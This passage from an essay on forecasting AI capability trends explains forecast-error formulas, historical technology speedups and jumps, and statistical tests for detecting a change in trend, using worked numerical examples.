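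The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m changes and extends it τ steps ahead. The forecast can then miss in two ways. The τ future shocks add up to a variance of K² × τ. The estimated slope also has a variance of K²/m, and extending it τ steps multiplies this by τ². Together they give

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks cause most of the forecast error when the forecast horizon is shorter than the record, and uncertainty about the slope causes most of it over longer horizons. Because the forecaster must also estimate K, the error band comes from Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than a normal distribution when m is small.

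Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date and checking the result against what happened next. They used 53 technologies with falling costs, including transistors, solar modules, chemicals and milk. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they allowed for this with a correlation parameter chosen to match the errors, the predicted and actual distributions agreed well.

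These histories include several breaks in trend, so the measured errors already include their effects. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which is a warning for anyone forecasting AI. Solar module prices had fallen by about 10% a year, but a forecast based on 33 yearly changes still gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

A hypothetical AI example shows the effect of a short record. The time horizon is now 10 hours, it has been doubling every four months, and K is half a doubling per quarter. The central forecast for two years ahead (τ = 8 quarters) is six doublings, to 640 hours. The rows below use the same slope and K but different record lengths.

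| Quarters of data at the current pace | Standard error | 90% band in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.6 doublings | 96 to 4,250 hours |
| 8 | 2.0 doublings | 46 to 8,850 hours |
| 4 | 2.4 doublings | 12 to 34,800 hours |

With one year of data, the band runs from almost no progress to tasks that would take a person about 17 working years. If shocks were as correlated as in the cost data, the band for eight quarters would widen to between about 20 and 20,000 hours.

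More frequent releases do little to narrow the uncertainty in the long-run slope. The average of m changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between cancel out. Ten models released over one year give a better estimate of K than two models released a year apart, but if the technology follows a random walk, they don't improve the estimate of its long-run slope.

This makes the forecast depend heavily on the last measurement. If that measurement is too high, the forecast is too high by 1 + τ/m times as much, because the error raises both the starting point and the slope. In the example, that factor is 1.3 with 28 quarters of data and 3 with four quarters. Most reasonable changes to METR's statistical model lower recent 50% horizons, so forecasts that start from the newest published value are more likely to be too high than too low. A regression through all the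 points is less sensitive to an error in the last measurement, but it is less accurate when the shocks are real and lasting.

### Progress by date or by production

Farmer and Lafond extrapolate progress over time using a generalised form of Moore's law, while Wright's law uses cumulative production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. A law based only on annual production did worse over short forecast horizons, and one that combined annual and cumulative production did worse over long ones. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between laws.

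Wright's and Moore's laws performed so similarly because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a constant yearly rate g, and cost falls as a power of cumulative production with exponent w, then cost falls at a constant yearly rate of w × g and the two laws become the same.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production speeds up. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years, cost falls by about 11% a year. When production starts doubling every year, cost falls by 20% a year. This departs from the trend over time that Moore's law extrapolates, but it fits the same relationship between cost and production that Wright's law uses. If AI progress speeds up because computing power or research effort is growing faster, the new rate of progress will last only as long as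 that input keeps growing at its new rate.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) calculates the uncertainty of forecasts based on production. If past production grew steadily and future production grows twice as fast, the τ²/m term becomes four times as large, because the forecaster is extending the relationship further beyond the data. The calculation assumes that future production is known, which it isn't in practice. Lafond and colleagues also point out that lower prices may cause higher production, rather than the reverse, because people buy more when the price falls.

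A more complex formula does not always predict better. Nagy and colleagues dropped a formula that used both time and cumulative production from their main comparison because it fitted past costs well but made large, erratic errors on later ones. This is typical of overfitting, where a formula fits the noise in its data. Similarly, METR found that giving each AI model its own flexible success curve did not improve predictions, although Nguyen and Fithian improved them with one flexible curve shared by all the models.

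### All the data or only recent data

METR's doubling time is 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on where the fit begins, which implies that the horizon will grow 13-fold, 48-fold or 295-fold in two years.

In Farmer and Lafond's tests, errors fell steadily as the window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, the longest they could test on a good number of technologies. A longer window reduces the slope error as long as the process stays the same. But after a real change of slope, the older data bias the estimate towards the old pace.

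The earlier example can quantify this trade-off. The horizon used to double every seven and a half months and may now double every four months. The forecaster can use all 28 quarters or only those since the suspected break. The table gives the typical forecast error two years ahead, in doublings.

| Quarters since the suspected break | Recent data only | All data, if the break is real | All data, if there was no break |
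|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Half a year after a suspected break in the trend, the full record gives a better forecast than the recent data alone, even if the break is real. After one year, a forecast from the recent data has the smaller expected squared error only if the forecaster is at least 60% confident that the break is real. After two years, 36% confidence is enough. These thresholds would be higher if the change in slope were smaller.

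The calculation assumes that the forecaster did not choose the window for its steepness. Someone who tries every starting date and keeps the one that shows the steepest growth will overestimate the new slope. Estimates from a recent window go wrong most often in this way. Choosing a starting date based on an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning model, gives some protection.

### Damping the trend

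A damped trend is a compromise for a forecaster who accepts the new slope but doubts that it will last. Each step ahead gets a little less growth than the one before:

growth over τ steps = μ × (φ + φ² + … + φ^τ)

The damping factor φ lies between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.9 per quarter, the six doublings in the example shrink to 3.8, and the forecast falls from 640 hours to about 144. Damping also introduces a ceiling that the forecaster may not notice. The total never exceeds 6.75 doublings, or about 1,100 hours, however far ahead the forecast goes. The damped trend is a Gompertz curve in discrete steps.

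After a suspected break, it often makes more sense to damp only the extra growth, so that the growth rate gradually returns to its old value instead of falling to zero. In the example, with the same φ, this gives about five doublings and a horizon of roughly 320 hours.

Damping fails when the cause of the growth persists. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes official forecasts of solar power that predicted a slowdown year after year while installations kept growing at the same rate. United Nations forecasts of birth rates repeatedly made the same mistake about a decline, expecting it to level off when it continued steadily. Both trends had to slow eventually, but forecasters could not infer from that when they would.

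For a trend with unknown causes, the essay suggests Lindy's law, by which a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. The essay dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the era ends within two. But the faster pace since 2024 is only about two years old, so the same rule gives it a 50% chance of ending within the next two. Lindy's law therefore supports a forecast of continued growth much more strongly than a forecast that growth will continue at its newest rate.

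### Averaging over curves

When several curves remain plausible, the forecaster can give each a weight and combine their forecasts. Averaging probabilities is safer than averaging dates or levels. In the reanalysis of METR's data, the saturating curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon, so it has no date to average. The other three very probably reach it by the end of 2029. With equal weights on all four, the chance of a one-month horizon by then is about 75%.

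Averaging the levels predicted by several curves fails if one of them is hyperbolic, because even a 1% weight on an infinite value makes the average infinite. Farmer and Lafond faced a milder form of this problem. Uncertainty about the slope makes the expected cost diverge far into the future, so they forecast the median instead.

The weights given to different growth curves are hard to justify from the fit alone. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared an exponential with a hyperbola for METR's 50% horizon, and a standard statistical criterion split the weight 0.55 to 0.45. The forecaster therefore has to choose the weights mostly from what they know about the causes of growth.

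Averaging reduces errors that differ between curves, but not errors they share. If the newest horizon is too high, every curve fitted to it will tend to be too high as well. A combined forecast can also hide the fact that the curves predict very different outcomes. At month 40 in the table of ceilings, the curve with a 100-hour ceiling gives 91 hours, and the curve with no ceiling gives 1,024. A forecaster unsure which to use might average the logarithms and report about 300 hours.

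## How often earlier technologies sped up

The history of other technologies can help a forecaster choose those weights. It provides a base rate, the share of comparable trends that sped up, which the forecaster can work out before seeing any new data. It also gives some idea of how long a faster pace lasts.

### A search for sudden jumps

The largest collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, others from a bounty the group offered or from image searches for graphs with sudden rises. The group dropped many suggestions for lack of historical data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, ranging from the height of buildings to the performance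 of chess programs.

They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. In the example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, and only five have passed, so the jump is 95 years:

size of jump = rise since last record / earlier yearly rise − years since last record

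For exponential trends, the same calculation works with logarithms. The researchers counted jumps of more than 10 years and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear and the new point well outside any plausible continuation of it.

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 |
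| Over 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| Over 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| Over 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused all 14 large robust jumps, because one event can move several trends. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of short messages 2,085 years ahead of trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend.

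These figures are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for trends with jumps. The share of trends with a large robust jump, 32%, is therefore a rough upper limit. Even in this sample, such jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points, and a trend had one about every thousand years on average. The count also depends on how hard researchers look. AI Impacts' earlier page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reported only about five verified jumps of more than ten years. The systematic search found 88, but 68 were not robust.

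The number of jumps also depends on which curve the researchers expect. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times relative to linear or exponential trends, but never relative to a hyperbola. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that this hyperbola predicted infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern. Ship size is the collection's clearest example of continuous acceleration, and that acceleration ended just when the curve predicted the fastest growth.

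### Jumps that begin a faster trend

A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know whether faster progress will follow. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a jump.

| Trend | Time of the change | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year |
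| Airspeed record | 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Book production in Western Europe | Soon after the printing press | Doubled in 104 years | Doubled in 43 years |

Grace concludes that a jump may make further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The link is partly arithmetic, because a steep enough change of slope automatically counts as a jump. When a slope becomes 14 times as steep, as it did for superconductors, a record set one year later would already be 13 years ahead of the old trend. The link also partly reflects selection, because people suggested trends that had visibly jumped, and a gradual change of slope would rarely have caught their attention.

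The 14 trends are 70% of the 20 that had any jump. The share of jumps that started a faster trend may differ, because many trends had several jumps. The data show only that at least 14 of the 88 jumps (16%) coincided with a change of pace.

A faster pace can also end abruptly. Five successive record-breaking pyramids raised the height of Egypt's tallest structure from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. AI Impacts cautiously kept using the old rate after one surprising record in such cases, and started a new trend only after two in a row.

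Some jumps were predictable from a narrower trend. From 1903 onwards, the speed of aeroplanes increased more quickly than that of ships, but aeroplanes did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could first fly that far without stopping. The record then jumped because it reflected sixteen years of improvement at once. A forecaster who had plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted this jump.

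### DNA sequencing after 2008

Something similar happened with the cost of reading a human genome. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked this cost since 2001 at the sequencing centres it funds. Its figures up to October 2007 come from machines using the older Sanger method. From January 2008 they come from "second-generation" machines, which read many pieces of DNA in parallel. Any progress these machines had made before the centres adopted them therefore appears as a sudden drop in cost.

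DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives prices for 2008 and 2022 and the total fall since 2001. Physics Today reported NHGRI's figure for September 2010. These figures imply the following pace.

| Period | Cost per genome | Average time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to January 2008 | About $95 million to $3 million | 15 months |
| January 2008 to September 2010 | $3 million to just under $40,000 | 5 months |
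| September 2010 to 2022 | Just under $40,000 to $500 | About 22 months |

The January 2008 price already reflects the new machines, so progress with the old method was slower than the first row suggests.

Physics Today also reported a speaker's 2010 prediction that the $1,000 genome would arrive within a couple of years. The prediction was reasonable, since at the five-month halving time the cost would have reached $1,000 around the end of 2012. But the fast decline ended in about 2012, before the cost had fallen that far, and the cost reached roughly $1,000 only with another generation of machines. A forecaster who had extended the five-month halving time to 2022 would have predicted a genome for a small fraction of a cent.

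In 2010 this looked like a slope change, and the faster decline lasted about four years. Over two decades it looks more like a level jump that took four years to complete, after which costs fell no faster than before. Forecasters could have anticipated this from the cause, because laboratories can replace an old method with a new one only once.

### Solar power and processor speed

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, made the opposite mistake with solar power, repeatedly underestimating how much would be installed even though the trend in installations had neither jumped nor changed slope.

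Suppose that yearly installations of a technology grow by 30% a year, but each forecast assumes that they will stay at their current level. Every forecast for five years ahead will be too low by a factor of 3.7, even if forecasters update the starting point each year. A series of similar misses in the same direction can therefore mean that the forecasting method is wrong, even when growth hasn't sped up.

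Long exponential trends can also slow down, as processor speed did. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* noted that in 1997 processor speed, storage and transmission rates were all growing by 60% a year. At that pace, computers in 2047 would be 10 billion times as powerful. The chapter also gave a safe prediction of 100,000 times, which needs growth of only 26% a year.

Muehlhauser and Rieber report in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor completes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The semiconductor industry's 2002 roadmap had projected fast growth up to 2016, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used that projection in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Actual speeds fell well short of the projection, and clock speed has not returned to its old trend.

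Growth in the capacity of memory chips slowed in stages. Capacity doubled every 18 months for about twenty years, then every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) notes that Gordon Moore, whose law describes the growth in the number of components on a chip, said in 2003 that doubling times would lengthen.

Broader measures of computing did not slow in 2004. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and the amount of computation per dollar kept growing exponentially. *Big and Small* (2010) describes the same pattern in particle accelerators. Each type of accelerator reached a ceiling, but new types kept the record energy growing exponentially, by a factor of 10 billion in 60 years. A change in one method's growth rate is therefore weak evidence that the whole field's growth rate has changed.

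Even when a trend is broad, forecasters can be unsure for years whether it has changed. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) reports that the computing power particle physicists could buy for a dollar doubled every 1.3 years for three decades. But the same data did not rule out a marked slowdown from about 2010.

### A century of information technology

Over longer periods, information technology has sped up. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six series: data storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers used only record-setting values and fitted a curve that includes the exponential as a special case:

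y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes exponential. When λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × |λ| years every year. If λ is −0.1, for example, a doubling time of eight years in 1900 would fall to about one year by 2000 and reach zero around 2015.

The estimate of λ was negative in all six series, and the difference from zero was statistically significant every time. With a century of data, Nagy and colleagues could therefore reject a constant slope, but they could not tell whether growth had sped up once or continuously. Two exponentials joined at a breakpoint fitted five of the six series slightly better than the hyperbola, even after a penalty for the extra constants, but the differences were too small to settle the question.

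*What Next?* describes the history of computing as a series of periods of steady exponential growth. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with separate electronic components, and every year from 1985, when manufacturers could put very large numbers of components on one chip. These growth rates lasted for decades, much longer than the fast decline in sequencing costs.

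*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) disagrees, and cites many studies in which technologies improved at constant yearly rates over the long term. But the two views would be hard to tell apart in a few decades of noisy data, because with λ at −0.1 the doubling time shortens by only 0.7 years in a decade. An exponential can therefore be good enough for most forecasts, even if the pace has increased over a century.

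### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Faster technological progress might also speed up the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs of this in US data. He defines a singularity as a point after which advances in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply, and he sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year.

In Nordhaus's model, growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour. If they are hard to replace, their scarcity holds growth back however cheap computing becomes. If they are easy to replace, production shifts towards the part of the economy that improves fastest, and growth accelerates. *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this can happen even if the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus derived seven signs of such a shift.

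| Expected sign | US data | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to industries with fast productivity growth | No such pattern | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No acceleration | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
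| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell | No |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth accelerates | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

Two of Nordhaus's seven tests passed. He estimated that the singularity was about a century away or more by extending the trends behind those two tests at their past rates, but an acceleration would change those rates.

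The tests are also slow to detect acceleration. In his simulation, rapid growth becomes obvious only when capital receives about 80% of income, roughly twice its share when he wrote. The tests would therefore give little warning if progress sped up in a technology that had only recently begun to affect the economy. They do show that a technology can improve quickly without soon speeding up the wider economy. The cost of computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

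### A starting probability for AI

AI Impacts' frequencies do not apply directly to the suspected bends in AI, which are far too small to count as jumps in its collection. OpenAI's o1 scored eight points above a line that rose about 6 points a year, so it was less than a year and a half ahead. AI Impacts measures each record against the one before. If progress then continued at 14 points a year, with a new record every three months, each record would be four months ahead of what the old pace would predict from the previous record, and AI Impacts would never count one as a jump.

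The history of computing is a crude but more useful starting point. Growth in performance per dollar sped up twice in about a century, which suggests a chance of roughly 2% a year. But AI goes through doublings much faster than early computers did, and speedups may depend on the amount of progress made rather than the years that pass. Computing went through roughly ten to twenty doublings for each speedup. At the same rate per doubling, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would have a speedup every six to twelve years, or a chance of about 8% to 17% a year.

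A forecaster might therefore start with a 5% to 15% chance each year that AI progress will move to a lasting faster pace. This range is a judgement based mainly on one technology, which was chosen because it did so well. To reach the 60% confidence needed in the earlier example to justify a forecast from one year of recent data, the forecaster would need further evidence from the new measurements and what is known about their cause.

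A clear jump should raise that probability, but the collection supports any estimate from 16% to 70% for the chance that a slope change follows a jump. The sequencing case is a reason to allow for a faster pace that lasts only a few years.

AI indices may jump less often than most of the 38 trends. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. An index that combines many benchmarks should be smoother than a record for one feature. The two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years' progress, although the image data covered only three years.

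None of the 38 trends involves a technology that did a growing share of its own research. Computers come closest among the cases here, since engineers use them to design better chips, and their doubling times did shrink over a century. If AI can speed up its own development much more directly, these base rates will understate the chance of continuous acceleration.

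## Statistical tests for a change of trend

A forecaster who starts with a 5% to 15% yearly chance of a lasting shift to a faster trend needs to know how much to raise that estimate after seeing new measurements. Statistical tests help by comparing how well one line and two lines fit the data. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the forecaster has to decide how much better the fit must be to suggest that the trend has changed.

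### A breakpoint named in advance

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, applies when the forecaster has a date in mind before looking at the scores. The forecaster first fits one line to all n points and adds up the squared errors, the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. This sum is SSE₁. Then the forecaster fits separate lines to the points before and after the date and adds up the squared errors of both, which gives SSE₂. The test statistic is

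F = ((SSE₁ − SSE₂) / k) / (SSE₂ / (n − 2k))

where k is the number of constants in each line. A straight line has two, a level and a slope. The top of the fraction is the improvement for each extra constant, and the bottom is the remaining scatter for each spare data point. A large F means that the second line removes much more error than it could by fitting noise.

If there was no break, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a constant spread, F follows a known distribution. For straight lines, the chance of an F at least as large as the one observed is

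p = (SSE₂ / SSE₁)^((n − 4)/2)

The formula holds only if the scores played no part in the choice of date.

### Eight points by hand

An invented technology has the scores below in eight successive quarters. The forecaster suspected in advance that progress would speed up after quarter 4.

| Quarter | Score | One line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 13 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
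| 3 | 14 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 17 | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 21.6 | 20.2 |
| 6 | 25 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 28 | 28.1 | 28.6 |
| 8 | 33 | 31.3 | 32.8 |

The slope of a fitted line is the sum of (t − mean t) × (y − mean y), divided by the sum of (t − mean t)². For the single line, the mean quarter is 4.5 and the mean score is 20, so the slope is 136/42, or 3.24 points a quarter. Its squared errors add up to 11.62. The slope is 11/5, or 2.2, for the first four quarters and 21/5, or 4.2, for the last four. The squared errors add up to 0.8 for each of these shorter lines, so SSE₂ is 1.6.

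F is therefore (10.02 / 2) / (1.6 / 4), or about 12.5. The p-value is (1.6 / 11.62)², or 0.019, so noise around a single line would produce an F at least this large about one time in fifty.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares the same two fits by adding a penalty for complexity:

BIC = n × ln(SSE/n) + q × ln n

Here q is the number of constants the forecaster estimated, and a lower BIC is better. The single line has two constants and a BIC of 3.0 + 4.2 = 7.1. The two short lines cross at quarter 4.4, so together they form one bent line with four constants: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend. Its BIC is −12.9 + 8.3 = −4.6.

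In large samples, a BIC difference of Δ corresponds to odds of roughly e^(Δ/2), which here would be about 350 to 1 in favour of the bend. Eight points are too few to justify such odds. AICc, a related criterion with a correction for small samples, reverses the result, with 15.0 for the single line and 27.1 for the bent one, because its penalty rises steeply as the number of constants approaches the number of points.

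### Searching for the date

More often, forecasters notice a bend and then look for the date that fits it best. When they try many dates, one will tend to produce a large F by luck. In the example, a forecaster who requires at least three points on each side can break the series after quarter 3, 4 or 5, which gives squared errors of 1.87, 1.60 and 1.87. On a straight trend, each date has a 1.9% chance of producing an F of 12.5 or more. The chance that at least one of the three does so can be as high as 5.7%, so the evidence is weaker than for a date named in advance.

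The Quandt–Andrews test, or sup-F test, takes the largest F over all the permitted dates and compares it with a higher cutoff than the one for a single named date. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives the large-sample cutoffs. When two constants may change and the search covers the middle 70% of the series, the cutoff at the 5% level is 5.86, compared with 3.00 for a single named date. A forecaster who searches many dates but uses the lower cutoff will wrongly find a break in more than a third of series that have none.

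These cutoffs are too low for short series. With eight points, even the cutoff for one named date is 6.94. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, shows that the problem persists in much longer records. He tested a seven-constant forecasting model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The large-sample table gave a p-value of 0.008 for a break, but a simulation gave 0.106. Andrews's theory also assumes that the explanatory variables keep the same distribution over time, which is false for the calendar date because it always increases.

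A forecaster can avoid both problems by simulating the cutoff:

1. Fit one line to the real data.
2. Generate a thousand artificial series from that line, each with random noise of the size seen in the data.
3. Run the full search on each series and record its largest F.
4. Take as the p-value the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

The simulated noise has to resemble the real noise. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's cutoffs perform poorly when the spread of the errors changes or the explanatory variables are highly persistent. They recommend a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies each error by a random factor but keeps it at its original date, so noisy periods stay noisy in the simulations.

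The Davies test, named after the statistician Robert Davies, corrects for the search with a formula. At each of several evenly spaced dates, the forecaster divides the estimated change in slope by its standard error. If M is the largest of these ratios and V is the total amount by which the ratio moves up and down from date to date, the corrected p-value for a speed-up is approximately

p = Φ(−M) + V × e^(−M²/2) / √(8π)

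Φ(−M) is the p-value for a single named date. The second term grows with V because a ratio that fluctuates more has more chances to be large by luck. If the ratio climbs from 1 to 3 and then falls to 1.5, V is 3.5. Adding the second term then raises the p-value about sevenfold, from 0.0013 to 0.009, which is still small.

The date of a break can be uncertain even when a test detects one. Hansen's best estimate of the date of a break in US growth was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed to stay reliable for smaller breaks, gave 1981 to 2011, which is wide enough to fit many possible causes.

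### Several breaks

Segmented regression fits a line that may bend but not jump:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c afterwards. Each further break adds another c and another τ. The forecaster fits the curve with no breaks, one break, two breaks and so on, and keeps the version with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Epoch AI used this method in its study of AI acceleration to choose between a straight line and a line with one break. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the dates in the series.

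A break adds two constants to the model, so BIC falls only if the sum of squared errors drops by more than 1 − n^(−2/n), where n is the number of data points. That is 41% with 8 points, 28% with 17 and 9% with 100. In a short series, noise alone can produce a drop this large, because two extra constants can absorb much of it. If the trend is really straight and the forecaster tests two separate lines at one date fixed in advance, BIC will wrongly favor a break 35% of the time with 8 points, 11% with 17 and 1% with 100. Searching over dates makes false alarms more common.

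The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard methods for finding several breaks in a series. The joint method finds the set of break dates with the smallest total squared error. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical in long series, but a stretch of data has the same squared error in every combination that includes it. Bai and Perron's program therefore calculates the error of each stretch once and combines the results. The sequential method finds the best single break, splits the series there and tests each part again. After finding a second break, it re-estimates the first, because the original estimate assumed there was only one break.

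Both methods need long series. With 17 points and at least three in each segment, one break can fall in 12 places and a pair of breaks in 45. Fitting two breaks requires eight constants (a slope and an intercept for each of three lines, plus two dates), or about one for every two points. A short record is therefore rarely enough to establish that a jump in level was followed later by a change in slope, though that may be a realistic history.

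### Updating with each new measurement

A forecaster who repeats a break test after every new model gives noise another chance to produce a significant result each time. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid this by keeping a running probability for every possible answer to one question: how long has the current regime lasted? They call this time the run length, r. H is the hazard, the chance that a new regime begins at any step. After each measurement, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each run length by π(r), the probability that a regime of that length gave to the new value. Each result is then divided between two possibilities:

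regime continues: P(r + 1) = P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H)

new regime begins: P(0) = the sum over all r of P(r) × π(r) × H

Finally, the forecaster rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A forecast averages over all the run lengths, so it moves gradually from the old pace to the new one as evidence accumulates.

Adams and MacKay assume that measurements within a regime are independent and come from one fixed distribution. A rising score doesn't meet this assumption, but its quarterly gains might. In the earlier example, the time horizon used to gain 0.4 doublings a quarter and may now gain 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gain of exactly 0.75 is only 1.28 times as likely at the new pace as at the old one. The table shows the probability that the pace has changed at some point during a run of such gains, for three starting probabilities.

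| Quarters with a gain of 0.75 | 5% chance of a change each year | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 17% | 24% |
| 8 | 27% | 43% | 54% |
| 12 | 52% | 69% | 77% |

After one year, none of these reaches the 60% that would justify a forecast from recent data alone. After two years, the threshold is 36%, and the cases with the two higher starting probabilities reach it. Detection would take longer in practice, because the calculation assumes that the forecaster already knows the new pace. Adams and MacKay's examples had far more data. One contained 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, and they set the expected gap between breaks at 250 measurements.

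### Expanding-window validation

All these methods judge a curve at least partly on data the forecaster used to fit it. Expanding-window validation instead tests how well each curve predicts later measurements from earlier ones. The forecaster first fits each candidate curve to only the earliest measurements and records how far its predictions miss the later ones. They then add the next measurement to the fit and repeat the process until the data run out. Finally, they choose the curve with the smallest average error.

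Epoch AI used this method to compare eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It chose the starting windows so that each curve had at least four or five points, then calculated the root mean square error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their six-month error, because longer forecasts would have left too little data to check them against. To test how stable the ranking was, Epoch repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation each time. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of the repeats also counted among the best.

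The eight-point example shows why the curve that fits best may predict badly. Below, we fit four curves to the first six scores and extend them to quarters 7 and 8, when the technology scored 28 and 33.

| Curve | Squared error, quarters 1–6 | Prediction for quarter 7 | Prediction for quarter 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.5 | 26.4 | 29.2 |
| Quadratic | 1.6 | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| Line with one bend | 0.8 | 30 | 35 |
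| Fifth-degree polynomial | 0 | 48 | 129 |

The polynomial has six constants, so it fits all six points exactly, including their noise, but its forecast for quarter 8 is off by 96 points. The bent line fits better than the quadratic but predicts slightly worse, even though the full series looks like two straight lines. Only two points came after its bend, so any noise in them directly affected the new slope.

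Other kinds of validation can miss this problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared its curves with a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a curve predicts each observation when fitted to all the others. The four curves scored within about six points of each other, although their forecasts were years apart. The method mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in the existing record, because it uses the results of later AI models to predict those of earlier ones. Ge and colleagues used the error on the fitted data, which is even less informative about forecasts.

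Expanding windows do not remove all hindsight. One of Epoch's candidates has separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to propose. Today's index scores for old models may also differ from those available at the time. There are also few independent tests, because the same later models appear in many windows, so a curve can win by predicting one break well even if it is no better at predicting the next.

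### How long it takes to detect a doubled slope

When a slope doubles, the score is one quarter's worth of old progress above the old line after one quarter, two after two quarters, and so on. If b is the old gain per quarter, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the old line is known exactly, the expected size of the change in standard errors is

z = (b/σ) × √(1² + 2² + … + k²)

after k quarters. The sum grows roughly with the cube of k, so early points add little and later ones add a lot. Eight times as much noise therefore delays detection by a factor of about four. More frequent measurements help less than one might expect, since eight times as many only halve the delay.

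The next table allows for uncertainty about the old trend line, which the forecaster estimates from twelve quarterly points before the break. The errors are independent and their size is known. In the two detection columns, the chance of finding the change is at least 80%. The cutoff is two standard errors for a break date named in advance. For a date found by searching the data, it is three, which is close to Andrews's value for one changing constant. The last column gives the number of points after which a slope change fits better than any single level jump in about 95% of cases.

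| Noise, in quarters of old progress | Points to detect, date named | Points to detect, date searched | Points to rule out a level jump |
|---|---|---|---|
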